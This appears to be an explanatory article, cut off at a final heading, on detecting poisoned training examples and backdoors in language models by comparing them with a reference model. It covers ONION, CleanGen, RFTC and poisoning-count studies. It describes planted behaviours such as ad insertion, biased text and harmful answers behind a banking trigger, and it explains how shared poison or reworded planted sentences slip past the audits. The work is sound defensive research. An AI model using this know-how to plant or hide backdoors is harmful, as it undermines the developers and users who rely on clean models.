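# Cross-model audits of training data for poisoned examples and backdoors

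## What is a cross-model audit of training data?

A cross-model audit checks a language model's training data by using a second model, trained on different data, for comparison. The auditor looks for text that someone planted in the data, or for odd behaviour that such text caused in the trained model. If only one of the two models trained on the planted text, their outputs should differ where that text affected the model's behaviour.

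A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that came next in the training text get higher probabilities. Perplexity summarizes the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of a text in a single number, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, explain it loosely as the inverse of the probability that the average token receives, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to about 1% per token.

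Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge and largely unchecked collection, much of it from the public web. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A common method is fine-tuning, or further training on a much smaller set of examples, often requests paired with good responses.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

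Suppose someone publishes several hundred web pages in which the sentence "The lighthouse opens at noon" always follows the invented word *velquarine*. A developer collects the pages along with billions of others and trains a model on them. Each page is a poisoned example, which is a training example that someone altered or added to change how the trained model behaves. If the model learns the pattern, it will print the lighthouse sentence whenever *velquarine* appears in a prompt. This behaviour is a backdoor, and *velquarine* is its trigger. A trigger can also be a phrase, a writing style or a topic.

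The lighthouse sentence is harmless, but the same mechanism can plant harmful behavior. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models repeat the text of their own prompts, which may be confidential. Without the trigger, a poisoned model can look normal. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to print gibberish in response to a trigger and then tested them without it, they could not distinguish the output from that of clean models by perplexity. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor way to find a backdoor, since a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

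Searching the corpus for strange text is not enough either, because the web is full of rare names, part numbers and bad translations, and nearly all of them are harmless. The auditor can instead compare the target model, which has been or will be trained on the corpus under audit, with a reference model trained on other data. After *velquarine*, a backdoored target model might give the word "lighthouse" a probability of 0.9. A reference model that never trained on the planted pages might give it 0.00001, because nothing in its training data makes that word more likely than thousands of others. (Both figures are invented.) After "The capital of France is", the two models give similar predictions.

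In *CleanGen*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this gap in real backdoored models. When the prompt contained the trigger, the backdoored model gave the attacker's desired tokens far higher probabilities than other tokens, while a model trained without the poisoned data gave them low probabilities. They divide the target model's probability for a token by the reference model's to get a "suspicion score". A high score is evidence of poisoning but doesn't prove it, because two models can disagree for other reasons. For example, a target model trained on medical records will give drug names higher probabilities than a general model will.

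### Three uses of the second model

An auditor can use the second model before training, after training or while the target model is running, and needs different access in each case.

Screening a corpus before training requires the data and a reference model, but the target model need not exist yet. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) screens fine-tuning sets using only the reference model's answers. A small reference model responds to each request in the set, and if part of the response in the data shares few word sequences with the reference answer, the example goes on to a further check. A line about a lighthouse planted in an unrelated translation or answer would stand out this way. Screens that score how surprising a text is also need the reference model's token probabilities. The advantage of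 screening is that the poison it catches never reaches the target model.

Comparing two trained models suits an auditor who has a finished model but cannot inspect its training data. The access required depends on the method. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one technique that uses the difference between two models' weights and another that uses only their token scores. *Diff Mining* also uses only logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. An auditor with even less access can send both models the same prompts and compare the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing (2026)* tests this on model organisms, models that researchers have given a known hidden behaviour. One of them had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods tested missed this assumption and instead reported shorter and less detailed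 answers, a side effect of the fine-tuning. Comparing answers cannot find differences that never show in the outputs. This seriously limits the search for backdoors, since the lighthouse sentence appears only if one of the prompts contains *velquarine*.

The third use is to check outputs while the target model runs. When the target model gives a token a far higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the reference model. This requires both models' token probabilities at every step, and both models must divide text into tokens in the same way. The operator needs neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger. However, the backdoor stays in the weights, so the protection lasts only while the check is switched on. In tests by Li and colleagues, generation took about 1.3 times as long on average with CleanGen.

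### How researchers score an audit

Two rates describe how well an audit sorts examples. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags by mistake. One rate doesn't mean much without the other. Chen and colleagues compared their screen with ONION, an older filter that removes words one at a time and measures how the sentence's perplexity changes. On a Chinese–English translation set with rare-word triggers, ONION flagged 100% of the poisoned examples, but also 76.5% of the clean ones. Chen and colleagues' screen flagged 97.6% of the poisoned examples and 0.0% of the clean ones.

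The attack success rate, which measures the model rather than the data, is the share of test prompts for which the model produces what the attacker wanted. If 100 prompts contain *velquarine* and the lighthouse sentence appears in 92 of the replies, the rate is 92%.

A defence can remove most triggers from the training examples and still leave the backdoor working. Chen and colleagues also tried back-translation, which translates each input into another language and back to remove the trigger. It removed 98.7% of triggers made of a pair of interjections, but a model trained on the rewritten data still had an attack success rate of 72.4%, compared with 91.0% with no defence. The planted responses were still in the data, and the researchers point out that the rewritten inputs can themselves become triggers.

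### How many poisoned documents it takes

How good an audit has to be depends on how much poison an attacker needs. Researchers long measured this as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to survive post-training, and that 0.001% was enough for the attack that makes a model output gibberish. Even such small percentages amount to a great deal of text in the largest corpora, so the threat looked less practical as models grew.

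In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

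The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model with the backdoor should print gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team had the model continue 300 passages of clean text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

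The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, and in the successful attacks perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training data.

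When the team resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same language switch, and the rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

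Printing gibberish is an unusually easy behaviour to plant and measure, and the team chose it partly because it can be tested right after pretraining. The study does not show that such backdoors last. In a small follow-up test of the German switch, a short round of fine-tuning targeting that behaviour reduced the attack success rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model almost to zero. Anthropic wrote in its account of the work that it was unclear whether the trend would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

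Later work suggests that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for harder behaviours. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a software agent take an unwanted action after ordinary post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0.0% for all three model sizes they tested, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with one run per size. When they poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on up to 92.7% of prompts. These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 study, because the behaviour was harder and the backdoor also had to survive post-training. Success rose with model size in these experiments, but the largest model was well short of 13 billion parameters, so they do not show what happens at larger scale.

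Studies of fine-tuning support the principle that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they differ on how many are needed. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the principle for another agent behaviour, although no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Larger models may need fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed less poison than a 1.5-billion-parameter one when researchers trained only a small set of added weights. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples too few to plant a backdoor by themselves can do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

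The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were about as long, the largest corpus held about 155 million of them. A screen with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean documents, more than 600 for each of the 250 poisoned ones. The screen would also need a high true positive rate, because the attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents get through. Removing 60% of 250 leaves 100, the number that failed in the study, but if an attacker planted 5,000, the auditor would have to remove 98% to get down to 100. The study did not test any such filter.

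### The assumption about the reference model

All three uses depend on the reference model lacking the poison under investigation. Li and colleagues concede that nobody can obtain a provably clean model, and they require only that any backdoor in the reference model come from a different attacker. Chen and colleagues set the same condition for their screen.

An auditor may be unable to check even that, since separately trained models often draw on the same public text. Suppose the *velquarine* pages are in both corpora and both models have learned the pattern. Each model then gives "lighthouse" a high probability, so the suspicion score is close to 1 and the token looks no more suspicious than "Paris". Poisoned examples that reach both models from a common source are called shared poison. The results on document counts make this problem harder to dismiss, because a few hundred pages could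 in principle be enough to poison both models, however much clean text each developer has added.

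## How does a second model single out a suspicious token?

The simplest search for planted words uses only one model. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that attackers usually insert a trigger where it does not belong. In the paper's example, "I really love cf this 3D movie", the trigger is "cf". A language model gives "cf" a very low probability there and predicts the sentence better without it.

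ONION uses GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to compute the perplexity of a whole sentence and then of the sentence with each word left out in turn. If removing a word lowers the perplexity by more than a set threshold, ONION deletes that word. Qi and colleagues call this drop a "suspicion score", but CleanGen uses the same term for a different quantity that compares two models.

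ONION was designed to clean the inputs of a text classifier already in use. Across five attacks, two types of classifier and three datasets, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. In a closer analysis of one attack, the backdoor always worked when ONION missed the trigger and worked 18% of the time when ONION deleted it.

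The same test can clean training data. On a set of film reviews, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-word attack on one classifier from 100% to about 13%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the rate fell by only 3 points. ONION deleted some words of the planted sentence, and the classifier learned the remaining words as the trigger.

### Why rare words set off the one-model test

Perplexity depends on how improbable each token is, whatever the reason. If a model gives each token in a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.1, the sentence's perplexity is 10. Inserting one token with a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity to about 23, assuming the other probabilities stay the same. Removing that token lowers the perplexity by about 13, whether the token was a trigger or the correct name of an obscure village. A single model can't distinguish the two cases because it produces only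 one number for each.

Qi and colleagues found that ONION removed an average of 0.76 trigger words and 0.57 normal words from each poisoned input in their film-review test. Most of the normal words were rare. Their average frequency rank in GPT-2's training text was about 637,000, compared with 148,000 for the dataset as a whole. ONION deleted the trigger "mn" from one review, along with the normal word "screen".

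Removing "screen" rarely changes whether a review sounds positive, so the mistake does little harm to a classifier. It matters more in an audit that discards a whole training example because of one odd word. In the 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues, ONION flagged 76.5% of the clean examples in one translation set, 85.4% in another, and 58.7% in a question-answering set.

Those rates depend heavily on the threshold. Qi and colleagues tuned it on held-out data, while Chen and colleagues set it to zero because an auditor of an unknown dataset has nothing to tune it on. At zero, an example counts as poisoned if removing any one of its words lowers the perplexity at all, and many ordinary sentences contain such a word.

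A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets many poisoned examples through. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) set ONION to flag about 5% of clean examples. One attack in their tests used the words "instantly" and "frankly" together as its trigger. ONION caught about half of its poisoned examples in two classification datasets and 9.67% in a set of general instructions. Against the other attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a fixed opening phrase or an emotional tone, it caught between 2.4% and 5.8%, about what random flagging would achieve. ONION has trouble with the emotional trigger because removing any single word from an angry request doesn't make it ordinary.

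### The two-model test

CleanGen computes a token's suspicion score by dividing the target model's probability for the token by the reference model's, given the same preceding text. The score depends on how the two probabilities compare, not on how low they are. An obscure village name is improbable under both models, so its score stays near 1.

Li and colleagues treat a token as suspicious when its score is 20 or more. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a token never reaches that threshold if the reference model gives it a probability above 0.05, however high the target model's probability is.

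Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own letters, and an attacker has planted examples that make it advertise a restaurant chain. (All the probabilities here are invented.)

- The target model gives the restaurant's name a probability of 0.95 in the middle of a reply about diet, and the reference model gives it 0.001. The score is 950, and CleanGen flags the token.
- The target model gives the word "the" 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.5. The score is 1.2, and the token passes.
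- In a letter about arthritis, the target model gives the drug name "methotrexate" 0.8. The reference model, which has read fewer such letters, gives it 0.02. The score is 40, so CleanGen flags a correct word.

The third case is a false alarm that could change the output, because CleanGen would replace the word with one from the reference model, and a general model might produce the name of a more familiar drug. The ratio prevents false alarms on words that are rare everywhere, but not on words that reflect knowledge only the target model has. Adding such knowledge is often the reason for fine-tuning a model.

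### How CleanGen generates a reply

Checking each token as soon as the target model produces it would require one run of the reference model per token. CleanGen saves time by letting the target model work a few tokens ahead. With the setting that Li and colleagues used, each round goes as follows:

1. The target model generates the next four tokens and records the probability it gave each one.
2. The reference model reads all four in a single run and computes its own probability for each.
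3. CleanGen calculates the four suspicion scores and goes through them from left to right. If all are below 20, it keeps the four tokens and starts the next round.
4. At the first score of 20 or more, it discards that token and every token after it in the group. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the target model continues from there.

CleanGen must discard the later tokens because the target model generated them to follow a word that is no longer there. If the attacker's trigger is still in the prompt, the target model may produce the planted text again at the next position, but CleanGen checks that position too.

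A look-ahead of four tokens balances two kinds of waste. A shorter one runs the reference model more often, and a longer one discards more work when a token is replaced. Let *k* be the number of tokens in a round and *q* the probability that CleanGen replaces a given token. A round needs *k* runs of the target model and one of the reference model, and yields (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*) ÷ *q* usable tokens on average. Li and colleagues measured *q* at 0.089. With *k* = 4, five runs then yield about 3.5 tokens, or 1.43 runs per token, and no other *k* does better. The measured times follow the same pattern. Generation took 1.85 times as long as normal with a look-ahead of one token, 1.30 times with four and 1.93 times with twenty.

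The reference model can be weaker than the target model, as long as both use the same tokens. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning an openly available model on 2,000 examples from public datasets, 200 of which taught it to avoid harmful answers.

### CleanGen's results

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters. The table below gives each attack's success rate and the model's score on MT-bench, a set of general questions whose answers a strong language model grades from 1 to 10.

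| Planted behaviour | Success rate without CleanGen | Success rate with CleanGen | MT-bench without | MT-bench with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's in unrelated answers | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
| Writes negatively about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| Adds a line printing "pwned!" to Python code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Answers a harmful question after a harmless one about banking | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
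| Answers a harmful request joined to one about banking | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

The success rates fell from 20–77% to 0–3%, and helpfulness barely changed. Generation took 1.19 to 1.5 times as long, depending on the attack. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

Other defences did worse on one measure or the other. Further fine-tuning on clean data kept the models helpful but left the attack success rate at 76% for the two-turn banking attack. Removing some of the model's weights and then fine-tuning it cut the success rate of every attack to 12% or less, but MT-bench scores fell to between 3.76 and 4.70. Li and colleagues also paired the same two models in speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up generation in which a second model drafts tokens for the target model to accept or reject. The attack success rate stayed as high as 85%, because speculative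 decoding keeps tokens to which the target model assigns high probability, including the planted ones. CleanGen's protection therefore comes from rejecting tokens on which the models disagree, not merely from running a second model.

The exact threshold mattered little. With thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 50, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. This suggests that the tokens these attacks depended on scored well above 50. CleanGen also worked with four base models as the reference, and with references that carried a different attacker's backdoor.

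The least expected result is for Joe Biden, where CleanGen reduced the attack's success rate from 35% to 2%. An unfavourable opinion of a politician can consist of ordinary words, and a reference model would give many of them a probability above 0.05, so CleanGen would leave them in place. Replacing a few words early in a reply may be enough to change the rest, though the experiment did not isolate the reason.

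The helpfulness scores are weaker evidence about specialist models. The targets were general assistants, and MT-bench asks general questions, so few prompts would have required vocabulary that only the target model had learned. Before relying on CleanGen, a hospital would need to measure how often it changed a correct drug name.

Liu and colleagues tested CleanGen again in 2026, against three other attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023. They used the same threshold and the same look-ahead of four tokens. Without a defence, the two-word attack succeeded on 89.95% of prompts, the sentence-structure attack on 98.75% and the emotional-tone attack on 99.55%. With CleanGen all three fell to 0%. The share of clean prompts that the model answered acceptably stayed between 17.9% and 19.3%, about the same as for a model without a backdoor. (The measure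 is strict, since an answer has to be very close in meaning to one particular reference answer.)

ONION checks the prompt for anything odd, and it caught 3.5% of the emotional-tone attack's poisoned examples on the same instruction dataset. CleanGen checks the reply instead, whatever form the trigger takes. The planted reply in this attack was a fixed sentence about humanity and artificial intelligence, which a clean model would be unlikely to produce when asked to edit some text.

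This setting also favoured CleanGen. A fixed, out-of-place sentence is about the easiest behaviour to detect with a ratio, and the reference model was clean and fine-tuned for the same task. Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the defender has such a model and can read token probabilities. Both studies used 7-billion-parameter targets from older model families, so it is unclear how well the method works on the much larger models that companies now deploy.

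### Scoring the tokens of a corpus

CleanGen checks a model's outputs, not its training data, so it can act on a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. An auditor who has the corpus can apply the same ratio to the training text once a target model has trained on it. The auditor runs both models on each document, computes the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each actual next token, and examines the passages with the highest ratios.

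This removes the need to guess the trigger, because the poisoned document already contains it. In the *velquarine* pages, the two models' probabilities for "lighthouse", 0.9 and 0.00001, give a score of 90,000. The trigger's own score can stay close to 1 if the attacker placed *velquarine* at unpredictable points, because neither model can predict it there. The ratio therefore points to the planted response rather than the trigger, which is what ONION looks for. Later words in the lighthouse sentence may also score low, since any model given "The lighthouse opens at" can predict that a time follows. An audit that averaged the scores over a long document could therefore miss a peak of one or two tokens.

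Suspicious tokens are harder to single out in random text. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents taught models to print gibberish, but even a model that has learned to do so perfectly can't predict which random token comes next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would give each one a probability of about 0.00001. The score then depends on how much lower the reference model's probability is, and after a few lines of gibberish, the reference model may also start to predict more of it.

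Clean text can also score high, because the target model has trained on the documents under audit and will have partly memorized licence notices, addresses and other passages that recur in the corpus. Even a low false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than poisoned tokens. If 1% of the clean tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus scored 20 or more, the auditor would have roughly 6,000 false alarms for every token in the 250 poisoned documents.

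### The same ratio in data selection

Researchers already compute this ratio over training data for a different purpose, which is to decide what a model should learn from. They work with a token's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. A token's excess loss is the target model's loss minus the reference model's loss. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing probabilities, so

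excess loss = −log(suspicion score).

With natural logarithms, CleanGen's threshold of 20 corresponds to an excess loss of about −3. The restaurant's name in the hospital example scores 950, which corresponds to −6.9. Data selection favours tokens with high excess loss, which the reference model predicts well and the target model does not yet predict, whereas a search for poison looks for tokens with strongly negative excess loss.

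Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, introduced a version for whole examples called RHO-LOSS. They train a small reference model on data held out from the main training set. As the target model trains, the method draws a large batch of examples at random, computes each one's excess loss and trains on the highest-scoring tenth. Examples the target model has already learned score low because its loss on them is small, and mislabeled examples score low because neither model can predict the label. On a dataset of a million clothing photographs from the web, RHO-LOSS reached the accuracy of ordinary training in about one-eighteenth of the steps.

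To test resistance to bad data, Mindermann and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 10% of the examples. Their method selected few of these, while methods that prefer examples with a high loss selected far more of them than random selection would. This is encouraging for comparisons between models, but random errors lack the shared pattern that planted examples need to create a backdoor. The reference model's data would also be a problem for an auditor, because Mindermann and colleagues take it from the same source as the training data, and an attacker who had poisoned that source would have poisoned both.

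In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the calculation to single tokens in language models. They trained a reference model on curated text, then continued pretraining two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on web pages about mathematics. The models took every token as input but were trained only on the 60% or 70% with the highest excess loss. Compared with ordinary training on the same pages, this raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 16.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 10.4 points for the larger one.

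We can use the formula to predict how this selection would treat a planted token. At first both models give "lighthouse" a probability of 0.00001 after *velquarine*, so the excess loss is zero. The method keeps more than half of all tokens, so it might keep this one. Once the target model starts to learn the pattern, the excess loss turns negative and the token drops down the ranking, so selection should slow the backdoor's growth. But if the reference model has learned the same poison and gives the token a probability of 0.9 while the target model still gives it 0.00001, the excess loss is 11.4, and the method would choose the token for training ahead of almost all others.

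Neither study tested whether the ratio finds planted tokens. Mindermann and colleagues used random label errors, and the main experiments of Lin and colleagues measured accuracy and training efficiency. CleanGen's results concern text that a model generates, not the text it learned from. These three studies therefore don't show how many planted tokens the ratio would find in a real corpus, or at what false positive rate.

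The computation required is easier to estimate. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a comparison of methods for faster training, notes that RHO-LOSS requires training a reference model and making one extra run over the whole training set. The comparison leaves both out of its measurements because many training runs can share them. A corpus audit would need both, plus a run of the finished target model over the same text. According to Mindermann and colleagues, reading an example takes at most a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring a corpus with two models of equal size would take up to two-thirds as much as training one of them on it once. A smaller reference model would reduce this, and in the image experiments one with 21 times fewer parameters than the target worked about as well as a full-sized one.

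The table below sorts tokens by the probability each model gives them. A backdoor that only the target model has learned falls in the upper right, together with specialist vocabulary and memorized text. Poison that both models have learned falls in the upper left with the most ordinary text in the corpus, and no threshold can separate it from that text.

| | Reference model gives a high probability | Reference model gives a low probability |
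|---|---|---|
| **Target model gives a high probability** | Score near 1, so the token passes. Common words and well-known facts, but also shared poison that both models have learned. | High score, so the audit flags the token. Poison that only the target model has learned, but also specialist terms and memorized passages. |
| **Target model gives a low probability** | Score below 1, so the token passes. Text that the target model has yet to learn, which data selection would favour. | Score often near 1, though it can be high if the reference model's probability is far lower. Rare names, errors, random text and poison that neither model has learned. |

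## How does a second model flag whole training examples before training?

Before training, the auditor can compare each stored response with the reference model's answer to the same prompt. Scoring the corpus's tokens isn't possible at this stage because it requires a target model that has already trained on them. The comparison suits fine-tuning sets but doesn't carry over directly to a pretraining corpus, because a web page has no separate prompt.

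RFTC (Reference-Filtration and Tfidf-Clustering), a 2025 screen by Chen and colleagues, uses a reference filter to make this comparison. It then clusters the suspicious responses by wording, because an attacker's planted outputs tend to resemble one another. Unlike CleanGen, RFTC works even if the reference and target models divide text into tokens differently.

### Measuring the overlap

RFTC cuts the stored response into sentences and lists the pairs of neighbouring words in each one. It then calculates what share of those pairs also occur in the reference model's answer. The example's score is the lowest share that any of its sentences achieves, on a scale from 0 to 100:

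score = 100 × the minimum, over all sentences, of (word pairs also in the reference answer ÷ word pairs in the sentence).

An example that scores below 10 is suspicious.

Suppose a translation set contains the response "The ferry leaves from the north pier. The lighthouse opens at noon", and an attacker planted the second sentence. The reference model translates the same source text as "The ferry departs from the north pier". Four of the six word pairs in the first sentence of the response also occur in the model's translation, so that sentence scores 67. None of the four pairs in the second sentence do, so the whole example scores 0 and is marked suspicious. If the response were not split into sentences before scoring, four of its eleven pairs would match, and the example would pass with a score of 36.

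Chen and colleagues also tried single words and groups of three, but pairs gave the best balance. Single words missed too many poisoned examples. The lighthouse sentence, for instance, scores 20 just because it shares the word "the" with the reference answer. Groups of three caught almost all the poisoned examples but also flagged many correct responses.

### Grouping the suspicious responses

A low score can also mean that the reference model translated badly, or that two good translations use different words. To separate these cases from poison, RFTC turns each suspicious response into a list of word weights called a TF-IDF vector. A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in that response and rare in the others. The k-means algorithm then groups the vectors into clusters around central points. RFTC tries up to ten clusters and stops adding them when another would barely reduce the distances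 within clusters.

Responses that share a planted sentence lie close together, while clean responses on varied topics are scattered. RFTC therefore keeps only the cluster whose members are farthest from their centre on average.

This rule can remove examples even when nobody has poisoned the data. Chen and colleagues ran RFTC on clean versions of their three datasets, and it discarded 4.74%, 0.04% and 9.42% of the examples. An auditor therefore can't treat the removals as evidence of an attack.

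### What RFTC caught

The experiments used two Chinese–English translation sets, IWSLT2017 and WMT18, and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The triggers were rare strings such as "GF", pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a particular sentence structure. The planted output was a fixed, unrelated sentence, such as "But this is a wrong answer" after a correct answer. The researchers poisoned 1%, 2% and 5% of the data for the three kinds of trigger, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 with and without filtering.

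| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned examples flagged | Attack success rate without filtering | Attack success rate after RFTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 | Rare words | 97.6% | 91.8% | 0% |
| IWSLT2017 | Interjection pairs | 97.1% | 91.0% | 0% |
| IWSLT2017 | Sentence structure | 96.2% | 90.1% | 0% |
| WMT18 | Rare words | 99.7% | 91.3% | 0% |
| WMT18 | Interjection pairs | 99.7% | 88.7% | 0% |
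| WMT18 | Sentence structure | 99.8% | 79.9% | 0% |
| CoQA | Rare words | 96.1% | 98.0% | 0% |
| CoQA | Interjection pairs | 95.9% | 98.7% | 0% |
| CoQA | Sentence structure | 98.2% | 88.0% | 0% |

The false positive rate was 0.0% in all nine cases. RFTC missed up to 4% of the poisoned examples, but too few remained to create a working backdoor. It also needed about a fifth as much computation per example as ONION.

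GraCeFul, a rival method that clusters examples by how each would change the model's weights, was less consistent. On CoQA it flagged 17% to 21% of the clean examples. On a sample of IWSLT2017 with rare-word triggers, it found only about half of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 78.8% of the time.

The planted sentences were easy for both stages of RFTC to catch. They had nothing to do with the prompt, so they shared few word pairs with the reference answer, and they recurred word for word, so they formed tight clusters. A subtler attack could get past the overlap test. If the attacker changed "north pier" to "south pier" in the ferry sentence, two of its six word pairs would still match, and the example would pass with a score of 33.

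### What each stage adds

Chen and colleagues also ran each stage separately on 10,000 examples from IWSLT2017. The table gives true and false positive rates at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%.

| Trigger | Reference filter alone | Clustering alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% true, 14.9% false | 99.7% true, 23.2% false | 65.4% true, 0.0% false |
| Interjection pairs | 100% true, 14.7% false | 67.8% true, 23.5% false | 98.7% true, 0.0% false |
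| Sentence structure | 100% true, 14.7% false | 99.0% true, 43.8% false | 99.0% true, 0.0% false |

The reference filter found every poisoned example but also flagged about 15% of the clean ones. Clustering alone did worse, because the poisoned examples were too few to have much influence on where the clusters formed. Filtering first removes most of the clean examples, so the poison makes up a larger share of what remains. Filtering also makes clustering feasible on larger sets. A machine with 256 gigabytes of memory could not cluster the full IWSLT2017 set without it.

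In the table's one poor result, the full method missed 34.6% of the poisoned examples with rare-word triggers, although the reference filter had flagged them all. The attack used three planted sentences, so the most likely explanation is that one of them ended up in the cluster that RFTC kept. The published scores imply that the 1% rate applied to each sentence separately, in which case about 100 examples with the same planted sentence survived filtering. That could well be enough for a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues planted their language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo with fewer examples, though the model and the behaviour were different.

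Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GradSentry* that clustering is unreliable when poison is very rare or makes up most of the data. Their method uses neither clustering nor a second model. It calculates how each example would change the final layer of the model about to be fine-tuned, and flags the example if that change is spread over many directions instead of a few. In 16 tests on question-answering data, all with a fixed planted phrase and a poisoning rate of 10%, GradSentry found every poisoned example and reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

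GradSentry also raised many false alarms. On the WebQA dataset, its F1 score was 70% to 73%. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flags that are right, so these scores mean that only 53% to 58% of the flags were right. At that poisoning rate, GradSentry must have flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples.

The same experiments show an advantage of removing poison before training instead of correcting the finished model's output. On the Natural Questions dataset with rare-word triggers, the model answered 74.6% of clean questions correctly without any defence and 75.0% after GradSentry had filtered its training data. CleanGen, which corrects the output, stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on these questions to 33.6%. Li and colleagues found a much smaller loss with general questions.

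### How good the reference model has to be

The reference model in the translation experiments had 78 million parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as the target. Chen and colleagues tested six others as well. All seven found at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples, so the false positive rate of the reference filter is the more useful comparison:

| Parameters in the reference model | False positive rate |
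|---|---|
| 2 million | 29.7% |
| 9 million | 16.7% |
| 22 million | 15.4% |
| 49 million | 13.5% |
| 78 million | 14.9% |
| 101 million | 15.0% |
| 610 million | 13.8% |

The smallest model translated so badly that its answers often differed from correct responses. Increasing the model's size beyond 22 million parameters made little difference. Many of the remaining false alarms are probably correct translations that are worded differently, so a better translator would not prevent them.

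RFTC uses an existing reference model, whereas the older *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains one on data that the auditor trusts. This trusted sample is by default a fifth the size of the training set. One network learns to generate similar examples, which are added to the sample until it is as big as the training set. A second network, the "mimic model", then learns to score how closely an example resembles the enlarged sample. De-Pois flags any example whose score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the sample's mean. If the scores of clean examples follow a normal distribution, this threshold flags about 2.5% of them.

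De-Pois uses a mimic model to imitate a target model trained on clean data. It needs only the mimic model's score and never runs the actual target model, so it can screen data before training, as RFTC does.

The 2021 tests of De-Pois used small images, a set of 862 points in a plane and the sale prices of 1,460 houses, but no text. With the default trusted sample, De-Pois classified between 78% and 93% of examples correctly, depending on the attack. Accuracy fell from about 90% to about 70% on average as the trusted sample shrank from 5% of the training set to 0.5%. Accuracy also fell by about 10% when some of the trusted data was poisoned. In a corpus of 100 million documents, even a 0.5% sample would require someone to check that 500,000 documents are clean.

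Researchers working on images have since moved towards ready-made models too. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) screen images by combining an existing model with a simple classifier that learns to separate clean images from poisoned ones. The classifier must be trained on examples of the attacks it is meant to catch.

### How many flags are right

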